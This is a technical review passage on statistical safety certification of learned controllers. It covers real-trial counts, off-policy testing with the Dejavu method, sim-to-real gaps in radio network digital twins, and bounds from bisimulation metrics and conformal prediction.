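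A controller with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 299 trials without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need either a controller much better than the limit or a longer test that allows some failures.

Pairing the trials with simulations doesn't reduce the number needed for a reliable controller. The real failure rate is at most the sum of two rates:

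real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate at which the simulation succeeds but the machine fails

Unlimited simulation can determine how often the controller fails in simulation, but real trials are needed to determine how often it succeeds in simulation and fails in reality. If this mismatch occurs in none of 60 paired trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 4.9%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes 299 pairs with no mismatch, as many real trials as a test without a simulator would need. If the simulated failure rate is 0.5%, the mismatch rate must also be below 0.5% to keep the total below 1%, which takes 598 pairs.

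The usual formula for the standard error can hide this problem, because it has the same flaw as the Wald interval. A controller that fails 1% of the time has a 55% chance of completing 60 real trials without a failure. If the paired simulations also succeed, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The interval that Badithela and colleagues used remains valid for small samples.

A simulator can reduce the number of real trials needed by showing where failures are likely. With importance sampling, engineers run more real trials in those conditions, then weight the results by how common each condition is. Suppose every failure occurs in the windiest 5% of flights. Keeping the overall failure rate below 1% then only requires a failure rate below 20% in those flights, and 14 successes in a row would show that with 95% confidence. But those 14 flights provide no evidence about the other 95%.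 If failures actually come from a weak battery that the simulator leaves out, the engineers will have tested the wrong conditions.

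## Testing a new controller on data recorded under the old one

Paired trials require engineers to run a controller on the real machine before they know whether it is safe. If an older controller is in service, engineers can use its recordings to estimate how a replacement would have performed. This is called off-policy evaluation because the controller under test (the candidate) is not the one that produced the data (the incumbent).

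### Reweighting recorded runs

The incumbent's choices must be partly random. Suppose an incumbent switches a cell off 10% of the time at low load and a candidate would do so 20% of the time. In the records, switching off has an average penalty of 0.3 and staying on has none. Each recorded switch-off counts double because the candidate would make twice as many. The reweighted average penalty is 0.1 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which matches the candidate's expected penalty, 0.2 × 0.3.

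In a longer run, each decision affects what happens next, so the ratios multiply:

ratio = candidate's probability of the recorded action / incumbent's probability of it

weight at step t = product of the ratios from the first step to step t

The probability of a run also depends on how the machine responds to each action. The chance of a given response is the same whichever controller chose the action, so it cancels when we divide the run's probability under one controller by its probability under the other. Engineers can therefore calculate the weights without a model of the machine.

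### Dejavu's test

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use these weights to decide whether a controller trained in simulation can go into service. Their method, Dejavu, gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit. A controller is safe if its expected total cost on the real system, with discount factor γ, is at most a limit ℓ. The test has five steps:

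1. Train the candidate in the simulator, starting from the incumbent and penalising large changes in its action probabilities.
2. Freeze the candidate.
3. Record runs of the incumbent on the real system, and give each run a score X, the sum over its steps of γᵗ × min(weight, cap) × cost.
4. Calculate an upper bound U on the average of X.
5. Promote the candidate if U + tail ≤ ℓ. If not, record more runs and check again, up to a maximum number.

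The tail, γᴴ/(1 − γ), is the most that costs after the end of an H-step recording could add. Because the weights are capped, X is at most B = cap × (1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ), a bound needed to calculate U.

Dejavu uses a betting method that keeps the bound valid under these repeated checks. Let M = ℓ − tail, the value that the average of X must not exceed. A notional capital starts at 1, and after each run Dejavu multiplies it by

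1 + stake × (M − X)/B

Dejavu sets the stake before reading the run and never risks more than half the capital. If the candidate's average is M or higher, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α, as with Mahboob and colleagues' bets. Dejavu therefore promotes the candidate when the capital reaches 1/α, however many runs that takes. This is equivalent to the rule in step 5, because U is the highest value of M at which the capital would still be below 1/α.

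### Tests with a fixed amount of data

An earlier method, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), fixes the number of runs in advance. It uses one-fifth of the recordings to find a candidate controller and the rest to test it (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, 2015).

HCPI accepts a candidate if a lower bound on its average reward exceeds a baseline. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) derives one version of the bound, which is exact but very cautious. With an allowed error rate of 5%, this version made no errors in 100,000 trials on skewed data. On a standard simulated task, HCPI used it to find a safe improvement from 900 runs, or from 400 with a better search for candidates. A version based on resampling the data needed as few as 50 runs, but its error rate can exceed the allowed rate.

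Two later methods also rely on approximate bounds. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Student's t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving controller when the candidate's resampling bound exceeds the current controller's estimated score, without accounting for error in that estimate.

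HCPI's guarantee covers each test separately. If each test has an error probability of δ, the chance of accepting at least one bad controller in k tests could be as high as kδ. With δ = 7.5%, this limit passes 100% at the fourteenth test. The original paper gave the limit as 2δ, and Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*.

### An error budget for every future test

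Dejavu instead fixes the total chance of error over all future tests, for example at 0.075. The simplest schedule, which also works for retesting in simulation, gives test k a fraction 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of that total, counting from k = 0. The first test gets 0.0375 and the tenth about 0.0007. For an equally good candidate, the tenth test needs only about 2.2 times as much data as the first, because the amount grows with ln(1/α), where α is the chance of error allowed for that test.

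Dejavu uses its data and budget more efficiently than this schedule. When it refuses a candidate, it tests the next one on the same recordings before collecting more. When it promotes a candidate, it passes that test's share of the budget on to the next test. It can reuse this share because the test made no error if the promoted controller is safe, and the lifetime guarantee has already failed if the controller is unsafe.

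Dejavu also has to reserve part of the budget in case it refuses several candidates in a row. It reserves half of the first allocation of 0.0375, so the first test gets 0.01875. If that test refuses its candidate, the next two get about 0.0094 and 0.0031. If the first test promotes its candidate, the second gets about 0.0271. If every test promoted its candidate, the share would rise towards 0.048.

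The first incumbent controller needs separate evidence, so Tangri and Calliess tested it directly on the target system and allowed a further 0.025 for error. The whole procedure therefore guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that no unsafe controller ever goes into service.

Reusing recordings is valid only if the recordings have no influence on the candidates. Engineers break this condition if they retrain a candidate to fix a problem that a refusal revealed, or if they tune the simulator to the current recordings. They can still learn from recordings of earlier incumbents.

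### Experiments on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks, with 20 random seeds each. In the first, a two-legged runner had to go as fast as possible without exceeding 3.21 metres a second. In the second, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, and in the third, a program had to cross a small grid without touching icy tiles.

The "production" environments that stood in for reality were also simulators, with altered parameters. The production runner had motors 10% to 30% stronger than in the training simulator, up to 10% less mass, and up to 20% less damping. The robot's commands also took effect one step late. On the grid, a move had a 30% to 40% chance of going as intended, compared with 50% in training.

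The comparison included constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains directly in the production environment and bounds how far each update is expected to exceed the cost limit. It also included HCPI and SPiDR, As and colleagues' method of penalising disagreement among simulators.

| Method | How it produces and deploys a controller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | Trains in production and deploys every update | Highest reward, but often over the cost limit |
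| HCPI | Trains on production data and tests before deployment | Safe, but hardly improved |
| SPiDR | Trains in simulation and deploys without a test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
| Dejavu | Trains in simulation and tests before deployment | Within its error budget, with the most reward of the safe methods |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of Dejavu's test. Each Dejavu candidate was trained for 4.1 million simulated steps, whereas in each round HCPI had only 64 production runs from which to find one. SPiDR's penalty also needed tuning, for which Tangri and Calliess tried four or five settings on three production seeds each. SPiDR's reported total of zero production steps excludes these trials. On a real machine, this tuning would have meant deploying untested controllers.

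Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm the 90% guarantee. Even if no unsafe controller were deployed in any of the 20 runs, the 95% confidence bound on the chance of deploying one would be about 14%, above the 10% that the guarantee allows. The guarantee therefore depends on the proof and its assumptions.

The published formula for the icy grid also contains a discrepancy. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the tail is 36.6, but the cost limit is 1.4, so no candidate could pass. The experiment probably left out the tail, because an episode ends after 100 steps and no costs can follow.

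### What a better simulator changes

Dejavu does not use simulated results to decide whether to promote a candidate. Even if a simulator produces a terrible candidate, the chance of wrongly promoting it is at most α. A better simulator tends to reduce the amount of real data a test needs, because it is more likely to produce candidates well below the cost limit.

Tangri and Calliess prove that the average number of runs needed to promote a candidate is at least

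2 ln(1/α) × (B − M)/(M − average X)

For the runner, the cost limit is 5, the cap is 2.72 and B is about 272. At the first test's α of 0.01875, this gives:

| Candidate's real cost | Smallest possible average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 425 |
| 2 | about 710 |
| 4 | about 2,100 |
| 4.9 | about 22,000 |

Large variation in the weights can raise these numbers. Dejavu adds at most 1,024 runs per test in this task, so it would probably refuse a candidate with a cost of 4 at first, even though that candidate is safe. In total, Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million production steps per seed on the runner, or about 27 hours of operation at 100 commands a second. The incumbent does its normal work during this time, so collecting the data adds no risk.

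Engineers can leave more room by training to a stricter cost limit in simulation, but theory is little help in choosing that limit. Even a total variation of 0.001 per step allows an error of 9.9 in the total cost, nearly twice the runner's limit.

SPiDR's safety guarantee, by contrast, depends on the simulator, because its penalty has to cover the simulator's error. The SPiDR paper also shows how ordinary domain randomisation can fail even when the simulators are accurate. In its example, an action earns a reward but may lead to a lasting cost. If the chance of that cost is 51% in every simulator but 52% in reality, training can produce a controller that uses the whole cost budget in simulation and exceeds it in reality. The two methods can be combined by training candidate controllers with SPiDR and testing them with Dejavu.

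A model can also make the test more efficient without biasing it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines a model's predictions with weighted corrections from the recordings, much as prediction-powered inference does with paired trials. In one simulated task, this method could accept candidates that differed more from the incumbent than plain weighting could. Tangri and Calliess decided against using the method because it triples the range of possible scores, which can increase the number of runs needed even when the model is good.

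### Actions the incumbent never takes

Recordings contain no evidence about an action that the incumbent never takes. Suppose the incumbent always keeps a cell on in some situation, and the candidate would always switch it off. The candidate then has zero probability of taking any recorded action, so every weight is zero and the estimated cost is also zero, which is a perfect score.

Thomas and colleagues point out that missing actions lead to an underestimate. This is cautious for a reward but dangerous for a cost. Tangri and Calliess assume that no weight exceeds the cap, and say this implies that the incumbent sometimes takes each action the candidate might take. But an action that never occurs produces no weight, so a certificate has to state separately that the incumbent sometimes takes each of those actions. Engineers can also check the average weight before capping, which should be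 1 but is 0 in the example.

Many controllers always give the same command for the same measurements. If the old controller does, engineers could add random variation to its commands, but they would then have to show that the randomised version is safe.

### Weights that grow with the length of the run

Small differences between controllers can produce very large weights. If the candidate is 10% more likely than the incumbent to take each recorded action, the weight after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A few such runs could dominate the average.

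The cap of 2.72 prevents this, but it lowers the estimated cost whenever it takes effect. Raising the cap to 13,800 would reduce this error but greatly increase B. Even a runner candidate with no cost would then need about 2.2 million runs to pass, instead of about 425.

The candidate therefore has to stay very close to the incumbent. Suppose both draw each motor command from a bell curve of the same width, and the candidate's average command is always 4.5% of a standard deviation higher. After 1,000 steps, the capped weights would average about 0.71, when they should average 1.

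The same problem occurred in the experiments, where the average capped weight was 0.80 for the runner, 0.92 for the robot and 0.98 for the grid. The assumption behind the guarantee therefore did not strictly hold in any of them. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the test could underestimate the runner's cost by up to 20, four times its limit. The true error was probably much smaller, because weights start close to 1 and the early steps count most. An assessor could still ask for an upper bound on this error, calculated from the recorded weights, and add it to U.

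Capping each ratio separately would be worse. With a cap of 1, the estimate could never exceed the incumbent's average cost, so the test would miss any extra cost from the candidate.

### Independent runs and unchanging dynamics

The betting method assumes that each run is an independent draw from one distribution. A hundred flights on the same windy afternoon are not independent draws from a year's weather. Flights on one battery charge are not independent either, because each starts with less charge than the last. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that many systems operate continuously without resets. Radio networks are an example.

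The machine's dynamics also have to stay the same. If a technician replaces a motor, the old recordings no longer accurately describe the aircraft. Reusing recordings after each refusal increases this risk because the data get older. The lifetime guarantee has the same limit, because a controller that was safe when it passed can become unsafe as the machine wears. Thomas and colleagues make a similar assumption and warn that their guarantees are only approximate if conditions change.

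### The range the recordings cover

Dejavu certifies an average over the conditions the incumbent met, in the proportions it met them. The weights account for the candidate's different actions and the states they lead to, but not for changes in outside conditions such as the wind. Because the guarantee is an average, Dejavu can certify a candidate that always fails in a rare crosswind.

Discounting can hide failures too. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps a second, an aircraft's crash after ten seconds adds only about 0.004 to the total discounted cost, even if every later step has a cost of 1. To certify a failure rate, engineers could assign a cost of 1 to the first failure in each run and not discount it. With Dejavu's cap and betting rule, showing a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence would then take about 1,600 recorded runs with no failures. Testing the candidate directly would take 299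 such runs, but the candidate would be in control during all of them.

The method also can't extend the operating range beyond the old controller's. If the operator grounds the aircraft whenever the wind exceeds 2 metres a second, there are no recordings from stronger winds to reweight. A new controller designed for winds of 3 metres a second must be tested in real flights at that wind speed.

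## How radio network simulators differ from live networks

In 2022, Li and colleagues identified the sim-to-real gap as a problem for Open RAN and noted that radio engineers had hardly discussed it. They asked how to measure the gap, how to reduce it, and whether controllers trained in simulation would work in live networks. They couldn't answer the last question with their demonstration because its "real" network was also simulated.

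The same year, McManus, Guan and colleagues also tested a controller on two versions of one simulator in *On the source-to-target gap of robust double deep Q-learning*. The controller moved a mobile base station around a simulated laboratory to maximise the users' total data rate. Adding an obstacle after training cut the average rate by about 17%, or about 12% if training had included random disturbances. In another test, the second version had two new users, and the rate rose from 83 to 94.25 megabits per second (Mbps). A change in score can therefore reflect an easier or harder environment as well as the controller's mistakes.

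Engineers have since compared parts of radio simulators with real networks. But many studies still use a second simulator as the "real" network, and some of the tests on real networks don't involve a controller.

### The parts of a radio simulator

A simulator's propagation model predicts how signals weaken with distance and reflect off buildings. A statistical model draws these effects at random for a general type of place, such as a city centre. Ray tracing follows individual signal paths through a 3D map of a particular place. The trees and vehicles on the map never exactly match the real ones, and engineers rarely know what every building is made of. Engineers may also leave out some physics to save computing time. In *oneTwin*, Zhang, Zhao and Liu (2026) limited the number of reflections and ignored scattering and diffraction (the bending of signals around edges).

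The simulator also needs a model of each antenna, which sends more power in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues used a standard pattern for the base station's antenna, but a real antenna's pattern may differ. Phones vary too. Demirel, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* that two phones can report different signal quality under identical conditions, because their manufacturers use different hardware and algorithms.

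The scheduler is the base station software that decides, roughly every millisecond, which phones can send or receive data and on which frequencies. Equipment vendors write their own, so a simulator's scheduler may make different choices from the one in a live network. Le and Nikaein write in *RAN Simulator Is NOT What You Need* that simulators also handle data packets differently from production software, which they describe as a major but overlooked problem.

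The simplest traffic model gives every phone an endless download. All cells then transmit constantly, so the interference between them is steady. Real phones request data in bursts, which makes interference come and go. User movement is also hard to copy from a live network, because operators often record only averages. Campoy, Vilà and colleagues note in *Digital Twin as a Service for 6G Radio Access Networks* that typical reports cover 15 minutes or more, too long to show second-to-second changes.

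The controller's connection to the network is another source of error. Lu and colleagues write that Open RAN simulators may simplify the timing of control messages, measurement noise and interactions between xApps. In a live network, a measurement can arrive late, or not at all if a phone doesn't support it.

### Signal strength around one base station

Zhang and colleagues measured the combined error of the propagation and antenna models. They drove around a university campus with a modem on the roof of a car and recorded the received signal power at about 1,500 points. The signal came from one base station in a live public 4G network. They tested only predictions of signal power, not a controller.

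Even when calibrated as carefully as possible, one ray-tracing simulator made predictions that were wrong by 7.81 decibels (dB) on average and by up to 46.96 dB. Decibels are logarithmic, so these errors correspond to factors of about 6 and 50,000 in power.

The oneTwin system reduces the error in two ways. It searches for building materials that bring the simulated power closer to the measurements, and it trains a neural network on both simulated and real data. The network takes about a second to update after each new measurement.

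On familiar test data, oneTwin's final error was 3.74 dB. This was 36.39% lower than the error of NeRF², a rival neural network, and 57.50% lower than that of the calibrated simulator. The paper's abstract presents the 57.50% reduction as a result on unfamiliar data, which contradicts the detailed results.

Zhang and colleagues collected the unfamiliar data in distant parts of the campus. While oneTwin was learning, its error there averaged 8.09 dB, 57.20% lower than NeRF²'s. The error eventually fell to 5.99 dB, still 60% higher than in the familiar areas.

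After the search, 45 of the 68 buildings were modelled as marble, the default, and 20 as metal. These are unlikely to be the real materials. They may compensate for other errors, such as missing trees, and this correction can fail when the receiver moves.

An error of a few decibels can change a controller's decision. Suppose a cell-switching controller moves users to a neighbouring cell only if their received power there would be at least −110 dBm. If the twin predicts −107 dBm but is 3.74 dB too high, the controller will move users who then receive only −110.74 dBm. The study used only one base station, so it couldn't measure interference between cells or errors in choosing between them.

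### Settings that operators rarely try

A controller must also predict the effect of changing a setting. Operators keep most settings close to their defaults to avoid disrupting service, so their data are a poor guide to the effects of other settings, as Song, Nam and colleagues explain in *From Digital Twin to Live Network*, an account from Samsung Research.

One reason is that the records contain few or no examples of those settings. Off-policy evaluation has the same problem with actions that the existing controller never takes. The other reason is that the effects of small changes in a setting are hard to distinguish from the much larger effects of traffic, movement and interference.

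For example, suppose engineers want to know how an antenna's downward tilt affects throughput, and other conditions make throughput vary with a standard deviation of 30 Mbps. They have 100 independent measurements, in which the tilt varies with a standard deviation of half a degree. If the tilt is unrelated to the other conditions, the standard error of its estimated effect is

30 / (0.5 × √100) = 6 Mbps per degree

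If the tilts were spread six times as widely, the standard error would be 1 Mbps per degree. Reaching the same standard error with the original narrow spread would take 3,600 measurements, which still wouldn't provide direct evidence about larger tilts. Even near the default tilt, more data wouldn't remove the bias if engineers had changed the tilt mainly in cells with poor coverage.

Song and colleagues use a digital twin called RealTraceNet to generate data on a wider range of settings. It combines real base station equipment with simulated phones, so it should avoid some of the errors of a simulated scheduler. Its statistical propagation model uses values from ray tracing at the site. A neural network generates users' movement and traffic, and is trained until the simulated network data resemble the commercial data.

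Despite this effort, the twin's data were only about 39% similar to the commercial data. Song and colleagues do not explain how they calculated this percentage, so the figure is hard to compare with other measures of the gap.

A model learned to predict KPIs from the network's state and settings using 100,000 samples from the twin, and was then adapted with 100,000 samples from the commercial network. Ordinary retraining on commercial data could erase what the model had learned about unusual settings, so the adaptation was meant to preserve what it had learned from the twin about the effects of settings and update only the part that depends on the real environment.

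| Training data | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Commercial network only | 12.8% |
| Digital twin only | 31.0% |
| Digital twin, then commercial network | 13.0% |

Adaptation removed most of the error caused by training on the twin, but the adapted model was no more accurate than the one trained only on commercial data. Song and colleagues expect the twin to help more where commercial data are scarce. If the test data also came mostly from settings near the defaults, the comparison can't show which model is better at other settings.

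They then used the adapted model to choose settings for base stations in a live commercial network. Average downlink throughput, the rate at which data reach users, rose from 131.96 to 141.56 Mbps, an increase of 7.27% (reported as 7.36%). The reported gains were 7.3% in a metropolitan area, 10.5% in an urban one and 12.5% in a suburban one. The overall gain is close to the lowest of these, so the metropolitan area must have dominated the average, unless the mix of traffic changed during the trial.

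This is the strongest evidence here that a model trained partly in simulation can choose useful settings for a live network. However, Song and colleagues do not mention a group of similar cells that kept their old settings, so lighter traffic or less interference could account for some of the gain. They also do not say how long the trial lasted or how often the model changed settings, so it's unclear whether the model worked as a continuous control loop.

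Song and colleagues argue that if the transfer from the twin had failed, the model would probably have chosen settings that didn't improve throughput. But they did not test the commercial-only model in the live network, where it might have done equally well. They also do not report the gain the twin predicted, so the trial doesn't measure the difference between simulated and real performance.

Their method assumes that the twin gets the direction and relative pattern of changes right, even if its absolute values are wrong. That may be enough to choose a setting but not to certify one. If the twin predicts 100 Mbps for one setting and 110 for another, and the real values are 80 and 85, it ranks them correctly, but a certificate for at least 90 Mbps would be false for both.

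### One controller trained on two twins

Campoy and colleagues, at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, tested how much detail a digital twin needs. Their controller divides a cell's capacity among slices, which are virtual networks that share the same equipment. They used reinforcement learning to train it on a detailed twin and a simpler twin of each of two cells in a real 5G network.

A cell's capacity depends on where its users are, because a phone with a good signal can receive more data over the same frequencies. Campoy and colleagues estimated it from phones' reports of signal quality:

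capacity = number of frequency blocks × width of each block × average data rate per hertz

Each cell had 273 blocks of 360 kilohertz, or about 98 megahertz in total. A cell's capacity would be about 490 Mbps at an average of 5 bits per second per hertz, but only about 295 Mbps at an average of 3.

The detailed twin used a separate capacity for each hour of one day, while the simpler twin used a single daily average that gave more weight to hours with more reports. Campoy and colleagues scored each controller by its reward as a percentage of the best reward they found by exhaustive search.

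| Cell | Trained on hourly capacity | Trained on daily average |
|---|---|---|
| A, suburban offices | 91.06% | 78.17% |
| B, urban homes | 93.03% | 92.69% |

In cell A, most users were in offices near the base station during the day and had good signals. In the evening, the remaining users were more spread out and capacity fell. The daily average came mainly from office hours, so the simpler twin overestimated capacity at night. Capacity in cell B changed little over the day, and the same simplification did almost no harm. A twin that is accurate enough for one cell may therefore not be accurate enough for another.

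The capacity data came from a live commercial network, but Campoy and colleagues trained and tested the controllers entirely in software. They appear to have treated the hourly values as the true capacity. If so, the detailed twin had an advantage, because the test used the same capacity model as its training. Neither twin included capacity changes within an hour, so the experiment can't show how much those changes matter.

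### New conditions in the same simulator

Demirel and colleagues, at the equipment maker Ericsson, tested whether one controller could handle many kinds of network. The controller performs link adaptation, which means choosing how much data to pack into each transmission. Too much causes errors and repeat transmissions, while too little wastes capacity. The usual method raises its estimate of signal quality after each success and lowers it after each failure, with a target error rate of 10%.

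The researchers trained a general controller on 240,000 five-second simulated scenarios with varied cell sizes, antennas, traffic and user speeds. For comparison, they trained a specialised controller of the same design on the same number of scenarios, in which every phone had an endless download. They tested both in five types of scenario that they say the general controller had not directly encountered in training.

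With continuous downloads, the general controller achieved about 10% more throughput than the usual method, or about 20% more when users travelled at 100 to 200 kilometres an hour. It matched the specialised controller in both cases. The high-speed result is good evidence that varied training helps with new speeds, because the specialised controller had trained on that scenario and the general one had trained only at speeds up to 108 kilometres an hour.

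Demirel and colleagues report that the general controller outperformed the specialised one about fourfold with bursty traffic and twofold with mixed traffic. Their plots show gains over the usual method, so these figures probably compare the sizes of those gains, not total throughput.

Many of the values in the "unseen" test conditions had appeared in training, including all those for cell radius, bandwidth and transmission power. The main exceptions were the highest speeds, chat traffic and a cell with only one user.

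More importantly, the "real" network was the same simulator with different settings. The tests included a working closed-loop controller, but they couldn't reveal errors shared by the training and test scenarios. For instance, if the simulator wrongly modelled how signals change at high speed, both controllers could score well in the tests but perform badly on a real train.

The size of the simulated network also mattered. Demirel and colleagues tried another design that processes information about each neighbouring cell and gives more weight to the most relevant ones. With nine cells, it achieved about 30% more throughput than the original design, but it had little advantage in smaller networks. They did not test more than nine cells because the simulations took so long. A live network can have thousands of cells, so the best design in a small simulation may not be the best to deploy.

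### Real trials without a simulated comparison

Other studies use real equipment but give no simulated results for comparison. *Sim2Field* (Ford, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned method for channel estimation, which works out how the radio path has distorted a signal so that the receiver can correct it. In over-the-air transmissions between a research testbed and a commercial phone, throughput rose by up to 40%.

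"Real" in that test meant a testbed, not a commercial network. The learned component estimated a signal's distortion and did not choose network settings, so it wasn't a controller. The 40% is the best-case benefit of adding AI and does not measure how far a simulator's prediction was from the result.

Samsung and the Japanese operator KDDI have tested a controller on a much larger scale. According to RCR Wireless (2026), their software adjusted the radio settings of hundreds of commercial 5G cells around Tokyo in a trial that began in late 2025. The companies reported that downlink throughput at peak hours rose by an average of 31%, and by up to 52% in dense urban areas. They published no figures for uplink speed, delay or power use. These results are evidence about live performance, but they don't measure the gap between simulation and the live network, because there is no simulated prediction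 for the same cells.

### Measured and unmeasured parts of the gap

The comparisons with real data cover only some parts of a simulator, and most of them do not involve a controller.

| Part of the gap | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Propagation and antennas | Zhang and colleagues measured the combined error in signal power around one live base station |
| KPI predictions | Song and colleagues measured a 31.0% error in a commercial network after training only on a twin |
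| Effect of changing settings | Song and colleagues measured a live gain in throughput but did not compare it with a simulated prediction |
| Changes in capacity over a day | Campoy and colleagues measured the effect of simplifying them, using data from two live cells but simulated control |
| New traffic and user speeds | Demirel and colleagues tested a controller on these only in simulation |
| Scheduler and packet handling | Le and Nikaein identify mismatches with production software, but none of the studies above measures their effect separately |
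| Control delays, missing measurements and interactions between xApps | None of the studies above measures these separately in a live network |

None of these studies reports the performance gap for a closed-loop network controller. To measure it, engineers would have to run the same controller in both a twin and the live network and compare KPIs for the same cells and periods. The traffic would also have to match, or a quiet week could look like an error in the twin.

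The live trials also provide little evidence about failures. Both Samsung trials report average throughput, which can rise while some users lose their connections. Song and colleagues leave call setup and retention (whether users can start a call and stay connected) to future work. Certifying a cell-switching controller would require evidence on both, particularly from the minutes after the controller switches a cell off.

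## Guarantees proposed for learned radio controllers

Researchers have proposed several guarantees that would limit how badly a learned radio controller performs or how often it fails. One bounds the performance a controller loses when it moves from a digital twin to the network. Conformal calibration adjusts an existing app so that it meets a KPI target with a chosen probability. A related method puts error bars on the KPI that a different action would have produced. For each guarantee, an assessor needs to know what range it covers, whether it holds in each context or only on average, which real data it needs, and what happens when traffic or equipment changes.

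### The distance between a twin and a network

*Provable Performance Bounds for Digital Twin-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning in Wireless Networks* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) describes the network and its digital twin as two Markov decision processes. Each has states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, probabilities of the possible next states, and a discount factor γ. The two processes share their states, actions and discount factor, but their rewards and probabilities can differ.

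The digital-twin bisimulation metric measures the distance between a network state s and a twin state s′:

d(s, s′) = maximum over actions of (difference in reward + γ × W)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance needed to make the network's probabilities for the next state match the twin's. Suppose a queue will next hold four requests with probability 70% in the twin and 60% in the network, and otherwise five. A tenth of the probability has to move from five requests to four, so W is 0.1 times the distance d between those two states. An error therefore matters more if it leads to states with very different future rewards. The definition is circular because d itself depends on W. Tao and colleagues solve it by setting every distance to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

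A controller's loss is the difference between its expected total reward and that of the best possible controller, measured from the starting state where the difference is largest. If D is the largest distance between any network state and the same state in the twin, then

loss on the network ≤ 2D/(1 − γ) + (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × loss in the twin

Computing d requires a comparison of every state with every other, and the work in each round grows faster than the fourth power of the number of states. Tao and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper version based on total variation, for which the work grows with the square:

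d_TV(s) = maximum over actions of (difference in reward + γR/(1 − γ) × total variation)

Here R is the largest difference between a network reward and a twin reward for the same action, even in different states. The first term of the bound becomes 2/(1 − γ)² times the largest d_TV.

The bound that is easier to compute can be too loose to use. Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards run from 0 to 1 and are identical in both processes, and the total variation is 0.001. Then d_TV is 0.099 and the bound on the loss is 1,980, although no controller can earn more than 100 in total. The error-growth bound used for robots is much tighter, at 9.9 for these values. Applying it once to the trained controller and once to the best one limits the loss to 19.8 plus the loss in the twin. The published bound also multiplies the loss in the twin by 199, so a loss of 0.5 there adds 99.5 to the bound.

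Even the tighter calculation gives a useful bound only if the twin is extremely accurate. If an average of 10 requests arrive per step and the twin assumes 10.1, the total variation is about 0.0125. The bound is then about 248, which is again more than the maximum possible reward.

### Estimating the distance from real data

An operator doesn't know the network's transition probabilities, so Tao and colleagues estimate them by trying each action in each state many times. The number of samples their formula requires grows with the square of the number of states. For a small problem with 100 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, estimating d_TV to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 15 billion samples of each action in each state. At one sample per millisecond, sampling one action in one state would take almost six months. A sharper standard inequality reduces the requirement to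 about 120 million samples, which is still impractical.

The proof also needs all the estimates to be accurate together, but the formula limits the chance of error for only one next state at a time. Correcting this would require only modestly more samples. A harder problem is that the operator has to try every action in every state, including admitting new users to a congested network. Tao and colleagues point out that sampling can take place before the trained controller enters service, but the sampling itself could disrupt service.

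The theory was tested on admission control, where a controller decides how many requests to accept for each of three network slices. The state records the waiting requests and the services in progress, and the reward is the expected profit. The controllers were trained in digital twins with errors in the profits, arrival rates or service times, then run in a second simulator that stood in for the real network.

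In hundreds of tests by Tao and colleagues, the worst loss grew roughly in proportion to the error in the reward. A similar set of tests gave nearly the same pattern for total variation, which they computed at only a few representative states. The results match the linear shape of the bound, but a bound a hundred times tighter would also be linear. Because they never calculated the bound's constants for this task, the experiments don't show how tight it is.

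The guarantee covers every state in the model, which makes it stronger than a guarantee about the average over starting conditions. However, it limits only the loss of expected total reward, not the rate of dropped calls. That loss is relative to the best possible controller, which may itself miss the KPI target in an overloaded network. If the arrival rate changes or a vendor updates the scheduler, the transition probabilities change and the operator has to measure the distance again.

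### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids modelling the whole network. It turns a single prediction into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability.

Suppose an app predicts the load on a 4G cell 15 minutes after it takes over the users of a 5G cell. On nine past occasions, none of them used in training, its predictions were wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 percentage points. These nine errors are the calibration data. To make an interval that misses the true load with probability at most α, the operator sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

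(1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

For α = 20%, this is the eighth error, or 9 points. If the app now predicts a load of 60%, the interval runs from 51% to 69%.

The rule requires the new occasion to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of the ten is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. This holds even if the app is inaccurate, but a poor app has larger errors and therefore wider intervals.

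Higher coverage requires more data. Nine errors are too few for a 95% interval because the formula uses the tenth-smallest error. A 99% interval requires at least 99 errors, and a 99.99% interval requires at least 9,999.

The 80% is also an average over all sets of nine errors the operator might have collected. An unlucky set gives intervals that are too narrow on every later occasion. A certificate needs a separate confidence level to account for this risk, and the zero-failure rule can supply one. If the operator uses the largest of 29 errors, the intervals cover at least 90% of new occasions with 95% confidence.

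Sometimes the operator can't freely choose the size of the prediction set, for example because there is time to test only a few radio beams. For this case, *Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (2026) fixes the set first and then estimates how often it will miss the true answer.

### Putting a black-box app inside a calibrated controller

*Conformal Calibration* (Simeone, Park and Zecchin, 2025) proposes that a higher-level controller calibrate the apps it manages. The controller only processes an app's outputs or changes the settings the app exposes, without retraining the app or looking inside it.

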